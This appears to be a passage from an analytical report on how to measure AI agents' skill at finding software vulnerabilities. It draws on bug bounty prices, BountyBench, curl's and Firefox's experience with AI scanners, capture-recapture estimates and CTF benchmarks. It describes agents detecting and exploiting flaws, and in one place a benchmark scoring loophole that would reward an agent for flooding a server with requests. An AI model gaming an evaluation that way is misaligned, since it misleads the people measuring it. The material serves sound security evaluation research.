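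These figures show no simple relationship between the price paid for flaws and the number found. The number rose in 2021 and 2022, as it should if higher prices attract more hunters, but then fell while the price stayed high, and curl had published 24 such flaws in 2016, before this bounty programme existed. The hunters may have used up the easier flaws, or the developers may have introduced fewer serious ones. One project with a handful of flaws a year is too little evidence to settle how price affects the number found.

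Several bug bounties fell to zero in 2026. curl ended its bounty programme on 31 January, according to daniel.haxx.se's *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. In March, HackerOne (2026) paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty because AI-assisted research was producing findings faster than open-source projects could fix them. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the project had no money of its own for bounties, so it stopped paying but continued to accept reports. A valid report about Node.js therefore no longer earned a bounty, although it was no easier to produce than before.

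Commercial buyers also changed their bounty programmes. Intel removed cash rewards in September (Cimpanu, 2026, *Intel ends paid bug bounties*). Mozilla's *Web and Services Bug Bounty Program* has been closed to new submissions since 11 September and should reopen in early 2027. OpenAI, by contrast, raised its top payout to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

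### When pay depends on who reports

Since 27 July 2026, GitHub has paid invited researchers much more than the public for flaws of the same severity. Suppose someone finds one critical, two high, three medium and four low flaws:

| Severity | Findings | Public rate | Invited rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1 | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |
| High | 2 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Medium | 3 | $2,000 | $7,500 |
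| Low | 4 | $250 | $1,000 |
| Total payout | 10 | $27,000 | $96,500 or more |

The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that the new rates cut pay by at least half at every level. Under the old rates, the same ten findings would therefore have earned a member of the public at least $54,000.

Even the order of the findings can change the total. A researcher qualifies for an invitation with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. If the invitation takes effect immediately, someone who finds the critical flaw first earns $10,000 for it and the invited rate for everything else, or $76,500 in total. Someone who finds the low and medium flaws first, then the two high ones and finally the critical one earns the public rate on the first nine and $47,000 in total.

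GitHub made the split to reward consistently good work, so being in the invited group is some evidence of skill. The extra money for each later finding adds no further evidence. GitHub also replaced its payment ranges with a single amount for each severity level. A medium flaw used to pay between $4,000 and $10,000, so GitHub could pay more for an exceptional one. Now it can do so only through a discretionary bonus.

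Google's changes in 2026 depended more on the type of flaw. In the spring it cut the base reward for memory-safety flaws in Chrome, such as reading or writing outside the memory reserved for some data, to $500. Researchers could earn more by showing that an attacker could reach and exploit the flaw. SecurityWeek reported that some rewards fell to a tenth of their previous size. At the same time, Google raised the top Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* reports that Google said it was prioritising categories that "remain more challenging for automated AI tooling to find".

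An agent that kept finding the same sort of Chrome flaw would therefore have earned less after the change, although its skill was the same. Google still expected to pay more in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025, so total payouts could rise even as the price of a typical bug fell. In October, Google quadrupled the base rates for Chrome memory-safety flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*).

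Policies like Google's could make payouts a better measure of skill in one respect. If buyers pay most for what current tools miss, a large payment is evidence that the finder did something those tools can't easily do. But this only helps when comparing payouts from about the same time, because the categories that pay most have to change as the tools improve.

Some rules put AI agents at a particular disadvantage. Mozilla now reserves seven days for its own automated tools to find Firefox flaws, partly because outside researchers had been racing those tools. This reduces the reward for speed, one of an agent's main strengths. Google stopped accepting AI-generated reports in its programme for open-source software, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, which quotes InfoWorld. An agent could therefore earn nothing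 from that programme even if it found many real flaws.

### BountyBench: putting a price on test results

In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) used past bounties to express agents' test results in dollars. They collected 40 flaws from 25 open-source systems, for which organisations had paid between $10 and $30,485, and rebuilt each system with the flaw still in it. One flaw, in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let users delete another user's project because the code did not check who owned it. This flaw and the invoice flaw both belong to the class CWE-639.

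Each flaw provides three tasks:

- **Detect:** The agent gets the code, access to any running servers and any logins it needs, but no description of the flaw. It has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it.
- **Exploit:** The agent gets a description of the flaw and has to achieve a specified result, such as deleting a particular Lunary project.
- **Patch:** The agent gets a description and has to change the code so that a prepared exploit fails while the system still works normally.

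In the detect task, the evaluator runs the agent's exploit on the vulnerable system and then on copies in which the researchers have fixed one known flaw. If the exploit works on the original but fails on a fixed copy, the agent probably used that flaw. A captured flag would not show which flaw the agent used. An exploit also counts if it causes certain kinds of damage, such as deleting data or making the server unavailable. This rule could reward an agent for simply flooding the server with requests, the problem CAISI found in CVE-Bench.

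The test can also underestimate an agent. An agent that found a flaw in Lunary that the researchers had not added to the benchmark would get no credit unless its exploit caused one of the listed kinds of damage. The test can overestimate an agent too, because every system was certain to contain a flaw, as in a CTF, so a search was more likely to succeed than on an arbitrary system.

For each success, Zhang and colleagues credited the agent with the original award. They tested eight agents, with up to three attempts at each task. Five of the agents used a simple scaffold that the researchers had written, and the others used the commercial coding tools Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The detect results were as follows, with token costs that appear to cover all 40 tasks:

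| Agent | Flaws detected | Awards | Token cost | Awards minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3-high | 5 | $3,720 | $123 | $3,597 |
| Codex with o4-mini | 2 | $2,400 | $70 | $2,330 |
| Claude Code | 2 | $1,350 | $185 | $1,165 |
| Simple scaffold with Gemini 2.5 | 1 | $1,080 | $66 | $1,014 |
| Simple scaffold with Claude 3.7 | 2 | $1,025 | $203 | $822 |
| Simple scaffold with DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | $125 | $115 | $10 |
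| Simple scaffold with GPT-4.1 | 0 | $0 | $44 | −$44 |
| Simple scaffold with o3-high | 0 | $0 | $368 | −$368 |

Three agents each detected two flaws, but their total awards ranged from $1,025 to $2,400. Gemini's single find was worth more than Claude 3.7's two. With so few successes, one high-paying flaw can decide the ranking. The payout also depends on the scaffold as well as the model, since o3-high came first in one scaffold and last in the other.

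Dollar totals exaggerate some differences in the patch task too. Claude 3.7 in the simple scaffold fixed 24 flaws for $11,285, while GPT-4.1 fixed 20 for $4,420, so Claude's total was about two and a half times as large for only 20% more fixes. Success rates on the exploit task ranged from 32.5% to 67.5%, and Zhang and colleagues gave no dollar total for it because programmes pay for finding and fixing flaws.

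The combined totals are even harder to interpret because they can count the same flaw more than once. The eight agents' combined figure of $9,700 for detect tasks is the sum of each agent's awards. If three agents find the same $1,000 flaw, it adds $3,000 to the total, although a real programme would pay only the first to report it. Counting each flaw once would give a total between $3,720, the amount the best agent found alone, and $9,700. The $69,508 total for patches has the same problem.

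When the researchers told the agents which bug class to look for, the combined detect total nearly doubled, to $18,705. The agents evidently had some ability that they could use only when they knew what to look for. But part of the increase could come from more agents finding the same flaws, so the value of distinct findings may have risen by less.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent could get a similar benefit by spending more on computation, since the CWE catalogue has fewer than 1,000 classes. With Codex using o3-high, 900 passes over the benchmark, one for each class, would cost about $110,000, far more than the awards. Trying only the 27 classes that occur in the benchmark would cost about $3,300, which might pay off, but a real tester would not have that list.

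These agents date from spring 2025, and current ones would probably detect many more of the flaws. The old results are still useful for checking whether payout size reflects skill. Memorisation probably doesn't explain most of them, because $7,920 of the $9,700 in detected bounties was for flaws that organisations disclosed after the relevant model's training cutoff.

### The case for counting money

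A payment is harder to fake than many other signs of success. The Internet Bug Bounty paid only after a project's maintainers had confirmed, fixed and published a flaw, so anyone could check what the money was for. Test results with a dollar value attached, such as BountyBench's, lack this advantage because nobody paid the agents. Real payments also reflect how much harm a flaw could do, which matters more to most organisations than how clever the finder was.

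Within one programme's price list, large differences in reward often reflect differences in difficulty. Under Google's spring 2026 prices, a memory-safety flaw in Chrome earned a base reward of $500, while a working attack through the browser's defences earned $250,000. An agent that earned the larger reward would have shown much more skill than one that earned the smaller. Small differences are weaker evidence of skill, and total earnings don't distinguish many easy finds from one hard one, because 500 basic flaws would have earned as much as one full attack.

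Earnings are most informative after subtracting costs, which shows whether running an agent makes economic sense. The calculation has to include failed attempts and reports that turn out to be wrong. In Pesoli and colleagues' model, the cost of a valid finding is:

cost per valid finding = (cost of generating candidates + cost of checking them) / number of valid findings

The profit per valid finding is then:

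profit per valid finding = total bounties / number of valid findings − cost per valid finding

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at $5 each and produces 100 candidate reports. A person checks each report for $50 and finds that 20 are valid. The attempts cost $5,000 in total and so do the checks, which comes to $500 per valid finding. If 12 of the 20 reach the programme before anyone else reports the same bug, and each earns $1,000, the bounties come to $12,000. The profit is $2,000, or $100 per valid finding.

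Counting only the 20 successful attempts would give a cost of $55 per finding and a profit of $545, more than five times the true profit. Profit also depends on the size of the bounties. If the programme halved them, the agent would lose $200 per valid finding, even though its hacking skill had not changed.

The cost of checking reports could change the BountyBench results just as much. Codex with o3-high made $3,597 after token costs, or about $719 per detected flaw. If it had sent one report for each of the 40 tasks and a person had spent an hour checking each at $100 an hour, the total cost, including tokens, would have been $4,123, turning the profit into a loss of $403. Automatic checks like XBOW's validators could avoid much of this cost.

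Profit measures how useful an agent is at particular prices and costs. When XBOW's agent topped the US leaderboard in 2025, it had earned less in bounties than it cost to run, but cheaper models could have made it profitable without making it better at hacking. A criminal would calculate profit differently, because the income from breaking into a company has little to do with what its bounty programme pays.

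Anyone using bounties to compare skill over time could revalue every finding on one fixed price list, as economists do when they adjust for inflation. At GitHub's current public rates, the ten findings in the earlier example would be worth $27,000 regardless of who reported them or when. This would remove the effects of changing budgets and special rates for invited researchers, but it would still count an easily found critical flaw as worth five times as much as a medium one that took months to find.

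## What do counts of confirmed bugs in real software show?

When a program's maintainers confirm a zero-day, that is strong evidence that the agent did not remember or look up the answer, because nobody had published one. The model may still have learned from similar flaws. In May 2026, a search of curl with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used curl's own list of past vulnerabilities to look for variants. Finding a variant this way shows that the agent can recognise a known mistake in a new place, which is a useful skill but a different one from finding a new kind of flaw.

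A total count of confirmed bugs is harder to interpret than a single find because it depends on how much effort went into the search, how many flaws there were to find, and how serious a flaw has to be before the maintainers call it a vulnerability. The first two are usually unknown. All three affected curl's count in 2026, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the changes as they happened.

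### A year of AI reports at curl

AI produced both useful and useless bug reports for curl in 2025. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025* described 809 potential issues from the security tools ZeroPath and AISLE. About 15% were real problems, or roughly 120 fixes. But the project was also receiving a flood of worthless reports from the public, and it ended its bounty programme on 31 January 2026 to reduce what Stenberg called "terror reporting" on daniel.haxx.se.

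The public reports improved from about March. *Approaching zero bugs* (Stenberg, 2026) put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15–16%, back to the 2024 level or slightly above, although reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all the reports involved AI to some degree.

Ending the bounty may have driven away careless reporters, but it probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. When Stenberg asked other open-source developers on social media, people from more than 25 projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend. The poll was informal, but those projects had not all just ended a bounty, so better models are the likelier common cause.

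*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan of 178,000 lines of curl code with Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic had offered Stenberg access to the model, but it was delayed, so somebody else ran the scan and he received the results on 6 May. The scan listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of review, curl's security team accepted one, with low severity. Three were false positives that pointed to behaviour already described in curl's documentation, and the other was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about 20 problems that it did not label as vulnerabilities, and few of these were mistaken.

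Many more vulnerabilities followed. The table combines the totals that Stenberg gave with each release:

| Release in 2026 | Vulnerabilities fixed | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|
| January | 6 | 6 |
| March | 4 | 10 |
| April | 8 | 18 |
| June | 18 | 36 |
| September | 9 | 45 |
| October | 22 | 67 |

Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the October release included curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. A malicious server could use the flaw to run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file, although this required an unlikely combination of conditions. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with the company's new OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for security flaws.

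curl then joined the service, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The last claim was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

By then the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Eighteen came out before the Mythos scan, so about 63 came after it, though a few of those may date from the week between the April release and the scan. The 18 include six flaws from the January release that have 2025 identifiers. If the 81 excludes those six, about 69 came after the scan.

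### How much did the May scan miss?

Two standard measures help to answer this. Precision is the share of an agent's claims that are correct, and recall is the share of the existing flaws that it finds:

precision = confirmed flaws / claimed flaws

recall = flaws found / flaws present

The May scan's precision was 20% (one of five claims). With so few claims, this is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

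The scan's recall can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities curl contained, but later discoveries set an upper limit. In July, the curl project listed 18 known vulnerabilities in version 8.20.0, which it had released a week before the scan. By mid-November, it listed 46 in the same version. If the scanned code contained all of them, the scan's recall was at most 1/18 (6%) on the July figures and 1/46 (2%) on the November figures. This limit will fall further if people find more flaws in that version.

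These discoveries show that the scan was not proof that curl was nearly free of vulnerabilities. Stenberg had warned in May, in *curl up 2026 summary*, that security problems certainly remained. He was replying to the countless people who had responded to the single finding by calling curl one of the most thoroughly checked programs in existence.

The scan is also weak evidence about the model's ability. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos found more advanced kinds of flaw than earlier tools had, and he concluded that the excitement about it was "primarily marketing". He was right that this scan did not support the larger claims. However, earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, so many of the easier bugs were gone before Mythos searched the code. It was also only one scan, while many people using many tools found the other 45 or so vulnerabilities over the next six months.

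Another short search makes a fairer comparison. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, apparently using OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues. As of Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, curl was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability. The maintainers may have confirmed more since, but the early result looks similar to the Mythos scan's.

The number of people searching for bugs also changed during the year. On 14 May, three days after Stenberg published his post about Mythos, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as it used to get in two months, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. AISLE (2026) credits the post with setting off a wave of research. That is plausible, though reports were already arriving quickly before the post. In July, the maintainers took a break and accepted no vulnerability reports, so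 a monthly chart would show a drop to zero unrelated to the code or to anyone's skill.

### Six to zero, and then a serious flaw

Results from curl in August appeared to offer a clean comparison between agents. On 24 August, Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security also listed no findings. AISLE then ran its own system and submitted 29 reports. Within days, curl's security team had confirmed six of them as vulnerabilities. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, presents this as a six-to-zero result for his company over the leading AI labs.

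The six finds are credible because the maintainers decided what counted and Stenberg had already published the empty results. The score is less meaningful because Mythos had searched curl before and the maintainers had been fixing what it found. An agent that has already reported every flaw it can recognise will score zero on the next scan, however many it found earlier. The remaining flaws are the ones that agent misses, so the next searcher has an advantage if it looks for different things.

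A fair contest would also have had Mythos search after AISLE. Something close to this happened three weeks later, when Tong used Anthropic's scanner to find the high-severity flaw that AISLE had not reported in August. The maintainers released their next version early because of it, so the flaw was in a version that users already had. The newest version at that point had come out nine days after Stenberg's post, so the flaw was very probably in the code when Mythos, Codex Security and AISLE searched it.

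AISLE's longer record is better evidence than the August score. Stenberg credits the company with at least 35 published vulnerabilities in curl over roughly a year, more than any other group or person. He also praises its "team of skilled humans", so the record reflects the work of those people as well as their software.

### When is a bug a vulnerability?

curl's count would look completely different if it ignored low-severity flaws. Of the 18 vulnerabilities in the record June release, 14 were low and four were medium. The May scan, AISLE's August search and the November scan produced one, six and five confirmed vulnerabilities respectively, all of them low. If only medium and higher severities counted, all three would have found nothing, and Anthropic's scanner would be ahead because of one flaw in September.

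Maintainers have to judge whether a flaw is a low-severity vulnerability or an ordinary bug, and they sometimes change their minds. In April, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release and then decided it was "just a bug", he wrote in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, which reduced that release's pending total from seven to six.

By November, curl's maintainers had chosen to be stricter about which reports they accepted. AI tools were combining curl's hundreds of options in ways that no real application would, and reporting the resulting odd behaviour as vulnerabilities. The maintainers couldn't dismiss every low-severity flaw, because a reporter can appeal and another body may then register the flaw, but they began to reject more of the cases that were very unlikely to harm anyone.

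This makes it hard to compare the precision of searches at different times, as these results show:

| Source of reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Real problems of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroPath and AISLE, 2025 | not stated | about 15% of 809 |
| Mythos, May 2026 | 20% (1 of 5) | 40% (2 of 5) |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 11% (5 of 45) | 91% (41 of 45) |

The November scan did worse than the May scan on confirmed vulnerabilities but much better on real problems of any kind. Four of its 45 claims were mistaken, compared with three of five in May. Stenberg thought the November reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the scanner's vulnerability reports, compared with about 43% of those curl received earlier in 2026.

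Some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as low-severity vulnerabilities in the spring. If a third of them had passed the older test, the scan's precision would have been 17/45, or 38%, with no change in the agent or the code. A fair comparison would have the same people judge both sets of reports by the same rules.

Maintainers and researchers may also want different measures. A maintainer can use a correct description of a bug even if its security label is wrong, although each exaggerated claim takes time to assess. Eleven of the 41 real problems were still waiting for a fix when Stenberg wrote his account. The label matters more to a researcher measuring hacking skill, because an agent that can't tell a harmless bug from a vulnerability would waste much of its effort when attacking a system.

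### Firefox: 271 flaws or three?

Mythos found one vulnerability in curl and received credit for 271 in Firefox that spring. The Firefox search used an early version of the model, and Mozilla fixed the vulnerabilities in Firefox 150.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also describes the change in quality that Stenberg saw. A few months earlier, open-source projects mostly knew AI security reports as "unwanted slop" that took little effort to produce but a lot to check.

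The difference between 271 and one is weak evidence about the model itself. Firefox is a far larger program than curl, and it runs code from any website its user visits, which gives attackers many more opportunities. Mozilla's engineers had also been working with Anthropic's models on Firefox since February, while curl received the results of one scan by someone outside the project. Judging Mythos by its result on only one of these programs would have led to opposite conclusions, depending on the program.

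In an earlier scan of nearly 6,000 files, Mozilla's security team used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and obtained 112 distinct reports. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, the team confirmed 22 of these as security-sensitive, a precision of 20%, and rated 14 of the 22 as high severity. At curl, by contrast, 14 of the 18 vulnerabilities in the June release were rated low severity. The two projects use separate scales, and a memory error is often more dangerous in a browser than in curl, so these shares don't show that the agent found harder bugs in Firefox.

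Mythos found more than 12 times as many bugs as Opus 4.6. It is almost certainly better at finding them, particularly since it searched after Opus had already found some of the bugs. But the ratio would fairly measure the improvement only if Mozilla had searched the same amount of code with the same effort and tools both times.

The severity of the 271 vulnerabilities is harder to establish. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* found just over 40 entries for Firefox 150 in the public register of vulnerabilities, only three of which credited Claude. It inferred that many of the others were minor or in code that an attacker could not exploit.

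The gap could also come from how Mozilla keeps its records. Its advisories have long grouped memory errors found during its own development work under shared entries. One entry can therefore cover many bugs, and counts of three and 271 could both be accurate for the same work. This also makes the number of entries a poor guide to how serious the bugs were.

In both projects, the people responsible for the code confirmed the flaws. Mozilla was also a partner in the search, so its confirmation is less independent than curl's. Mozilla still had good reason to be careful, because its engineers had to fix every bug they accepted.

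Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source projects early access to Mythos, has an even larger reported total of 129,000 flaws. What this total means depends on whether it includes everything the agents flagged or only what maintainers accepted. If the claims were unchecked, and maintainers everywhere judged them as curl did in November, about 117,000 would be real problems but only about 14,000 would be vulnerabilities. No such reduction would apply if maintainers had already confirmed them all. The total also combines many programs with different rules for severity, so it cannot show how many of the flaws were dangerous.

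### Estimating how many flaws remain

The organisers of a CTF plant the flaws, so they can calculate an agent's recall (the share of flaws it finds) exactly. For real software, the closest substitute is an old version in which people have since found many flaws. Version 8.20.0 of curl now has 46 known vulnerabilities, so researchers could give it to an agent without internet access and count how many the agent finds. The model's training would have to end before June 2026, when curl began to publish them. Even then, the measured recall would probably be too high, because known flaws tend to be easier to find than undiscovered ones.

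Ecologists face the same problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later see how many of a second catch have marks. The method is called capture–recapture, and it also works for two people who search the same program separately. If the first finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m flaws appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The reasoning is that the second searcher should find about the same share of all the flaws as of the first searcher's flaws. If the first finds 20 flaws and the second finds 30, with six on both lists, the second has found 30% of the first one's flaws (6 of 20). If the second has also found 30% of all the flaws, there are 100 in total. The two found 44 between them, so 56 remain.

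The estimate is rough because there are so few shared finds. A standard small-sample correction to the formula gives 92 instead of 100, with a 95% range of about 45 to 140.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the two searchers work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In each of these invented cases, the program has 100 flaws and the searchers find 20 and 30:

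| How the searchers are related | Flaws on both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6 | 100 |
| Same model, which can recognise only 40 of the flaws | 15 | 40 |
| Mostly searching different parts of the code | 2 | 300 |

When both searchers use the same model, the formula estimates only the number of flaws the model can recognise. Together they have found 35, so the estimate implies that five remain, but the true number is 65. A company that scanned its software twice with the same model could conclude that the software was nearly secure when it should try a different tool. Different scaffolds might reduce the overlap, but they wouldn't reveal flaws that the model never recognises.

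Searches that focus on different parts of the code cause the opposite error. So does fixing bugs between searches, because the second searcher can't find them. Mythos's empty list in August therefore can't go into the formula. Neither can XBOW's 208 duplicates on HackerOne, because nobody has published how many flaws the other hunters found on the same targets.

Two studies from before AI agents measured how often different people found the same flaws. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in Firefox, Chrome, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and estimated that at least two parties independently discovered 15% to 20% of them within a year. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had kept secret, and found that outsiders discovered and disclosed about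 5.7% of the flaws in a year.

Ablon and Bogart's lower rate partly reflects how they collected the data. Holders of secret exploits lose the ones that are easy to find, so those they still have tend to be well hidden. Ablon and Bogart could also count only public rediscoveries, not those that another group kept secret. Either rate suggests that in a year, everyone else finds only a small part of what one group has found.

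Those rates probably no longer apply where many people use the same few models. Stenberg says curl now easily receives detailed duplicate reports of a kind that people writing their own would not have produced. If 60% of an agent's finds were duplicates, there might be few flaws left, or other people might just be running similar agents. Overlap between the finds of different models, or between those of a model and of people working without AI, would be better evidence that few flaws remain.

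Stenberg suggests also looking at the age of each newly found vulnerability. If tools were finding nearly everything, the old flaws would soon be gone and only recent mistakes would be left to report. That had not happened by the spring. In *[Daniel's week] May 8, 2026*, he reported that curl's vulnerabilities had been in the code for an average of eight years when the project made them public, and that this average was fairly stable. One flaw that curl fixed in October had been in every release since version 7.15.0 in 2005. Human reviewers had missed it for twenty-one years, and the previous year's AI scans had apparently missed it too.

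## Does success on set tasks predict finding unknown bugs?

Counting the unknown bugs an agent finds is slow because maintainers have to check every report. A set of tasks with known answers gives a score within hours. That score would be a good substitute if agents that did better on the tasks also found more unknown bugs.

Researchers could test this by giving every agent in a group the same budget to attempt a set of tasks and to search real programs for unknown bugs. Maintainers would then judge the reports without knowing which agent sent them. The group would have to be large, because with 20 agents, a measured correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.8.

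Existing records can't show whether success on set tasks predicts finding unknown bugs. XBOW's agent did well on commissioned challenges and then on live websites, but it was a single agent and its developers kept changing it. Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and one in curl, but the two searches were very different.

### Five models measured both ways

Shi and colleagues ran a small version of this test. In their set tasks, an agent has to construct an input that reaches a chosen place in a program's code. They also gave five of the models 12 hours on each of 11 real programs, with no chosen place to reach. They scored how much new code the agents' inputs reached, which doesn't require a list of known bugs.

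A fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs, had already run on each program for 72 hours, so the agents started where easy progress had ended. The score for each program was:

score = (final coverage − starting coverage) / (100 − starting coverage)

Coverage is the percentage of the code that the inputs have reached. If the fuzzer reached 60% of a program and the agent raised coverage to 68%, the score would be 8/40, or 0.20. The agents also looked for bugs as they went, and the researchers checked their findings by hand.

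| Model | Set tasks with feedback | Set tasks without feedback | Mean coverage score | Confirmed bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 55.0% | 50.0% | 0.314 | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 26.7% | 0.290 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 8.3% | 0.298 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 8.3% | 0.282 | 2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 15.0% | 0.250 | 0 |

When the agent had feedback, meaning it could check how close its input had come to the target, the ranking on set tasks matches the ranking by bugs found almost exactly, with a rank correlation of 0.97. If the rankings were unrelated, a match this good would occur about once in 60 times. Without feedback the correlation is 0.67, and chance alone would produce one at least that high about 13% of the time.

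This evidence is too weak to show that set tasks in general predict discovery. It covers only five models, and half of the 18 detections came from one program, the JavaScript engine QuickJS. The open search used a preview version of the leading model. The confirmed bugs could include hangs and wrong results, so some may not be vulnerabilities. The set tasks were also unusually similar to the open search, because both required inputs that reach rarely used code in C and C++ programs, and five programs appeared in both. A good match between the two is therefore little evidence about whether web or cryptography puzzles predict discovery.

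Even the coverage score only loosely predicts whether a model will find bugs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached more new code in the Python interpreter than any other model but found no bugs there, while Qwen3.8-Max reached a third less and found two.

### Why a correlation could mislead

A larger study could find a strong correlation for the wrong reason, because newer models are better at almost everything. Their scores for translating poetry have probably risen along with their scores for hacking, but nobody would use a poetry test to choose a bug hunter. These six invented agents show the problem:

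| Agent | Flags captured | Unknown bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, first | 20% | 3 |
| 2024, second | 30% | 1 |
| 2025, first | 50% | 7 |
| 2025, second | 60% | 5 |
| 2026, first | 80% | 12 |
| 2026, second | 90% | 10 |

The correlation between flags captured and bugs found is 0.89 across all six agents, yet in every year the agent with more flags found fewer bugs. Flag scores could therefore help forecast whether next year's agents will find more bugs, but a company using them to choose between the two 2026 agents would pick the one that found fewer.

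Training experiments avoid this problem, because researchers can compare the same model before and after it practises on contest tasks. CTF-Dojo, a training environment from 2025, contains 658 CTF challenges. Training on 486 logs of successful attempts raised models' success rates by up to 11.6 percentage points on three test sets (InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench). All three consist of CTF challenges, so the gains show that practice on some challenges helps with others. To test whether the gains extend to real software, researchers could compare how many of the known flaws in an old version of curl each model finds before and after training. Any improvement might come from better use of tools or more persistence rather than a better ability to recognise flaws, but the model would still be finding more real bugs.

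Correlations also weaken when every agent scores near the maximum. Suppose that across agents of all strengths, flag scores and bug counts have a correlation r of 0.8. If the scores of current agents vary only a quarter as much as those of the whole group (u = 0.25), the correlation among current agents is:

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²) ≈ 0.32

The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with even scatter around the line. The test still measures weak agents as well as it did before, but it gives much less information about the agents people now want to compare.

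Agents with similarly high scores can also differ greatly in what they can do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on challenges that each test one skill. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. In the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) hardest simulated network, which requires an attack from start to finish, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

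Small differences in an agent's success rate per step become large over a long attack because the probabilities multiply. An agent that succeeds at each step 94% of the time completes all 20 steps of an attack only 29% of the time, while one that succeeds 99.5% of the time completes them 90% of the time. Real agents can retry failed steps, so the actual gap is smaller, but a difference of a few percentage points on single challenges can still determine whether an agent usually completes a long attack.

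### What a puzzle leaves out

A CTF player knows that a flaw exists, that it is in a few files or on one server, and usually what category it belongs to. Because only the flag counts, the player doesn't have to judge whether strange behaviour is serious, and can stop as soon as they find the flag. Someone testing the invoice site has to decide which pages to examine first, whether an odd error message deserves another hour, and when to give up on a site that may have no flaw.

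Knowing how common flaws are makes a large difference. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, asked models to label 150 pieces of code as vulnerable or harmless. About half were vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised 92% of those but also raised the alarm on 43% of the harmless ones, so about 70% of its alarms were correct. In a real program where one function in 100 is vulnerable, the same error rates would make only about 2% of its alarms correct:

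0.01 × 0.92 / (0.01 × 0.92 + 0.99 × 0.43) ≈ 0.02

The models in this test could only read the code. An agent that can run the program can check suspected bugs and discard most of the false positives, as XBOW's validators did, but every check uses some of the budget.

*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) put some of the missing difficulties back one at a time. Seventeen challenges had one published vulnerability on a single computer. Another seven had several computers, and most of these challenges included fully patched computers as distractions. In five more, the agent had to break into one computer to reach the next. The last three placed the target behind a web application firewall, which blocks suspicious requests. Seven models each had five attempts at every challenge, and one successful attempt counted as solving it.

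The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41% on single computers, about 26% on both kinds of network and zero behind the firewalls. None of the other models got past a firewall either. The firewalls were up to date and had no known weaknesses, so getting past one would have required a trick nobody had published.

Several models exploited one vulnerability in the test when its website was the only target, but none did when the same site was one of several in a network, even though the step limit rose from 80 to 150. The vulnerability was no harder to exploit in the network, so the models must have failed at something else, such as finding the right target or keeping track of a longer task. Some of the open models ran out of space for the history of their actions. The comparison shows that an agent can have a skill and still fail to use it, but these models are more than a year old, so their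 scores of zero don't show how current agents would perform.

### Searching for everything

In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) gave agents only a web address and the instruction to find every vulnerability. They tested nine combinations of system and model on three deliberately vulnerable web applications and ran each combination three times. An AI judge matched the agents' reports to a list of 108 flaws that security researchers had compiled for the applications, and a second step ensured each flaw counted only once.

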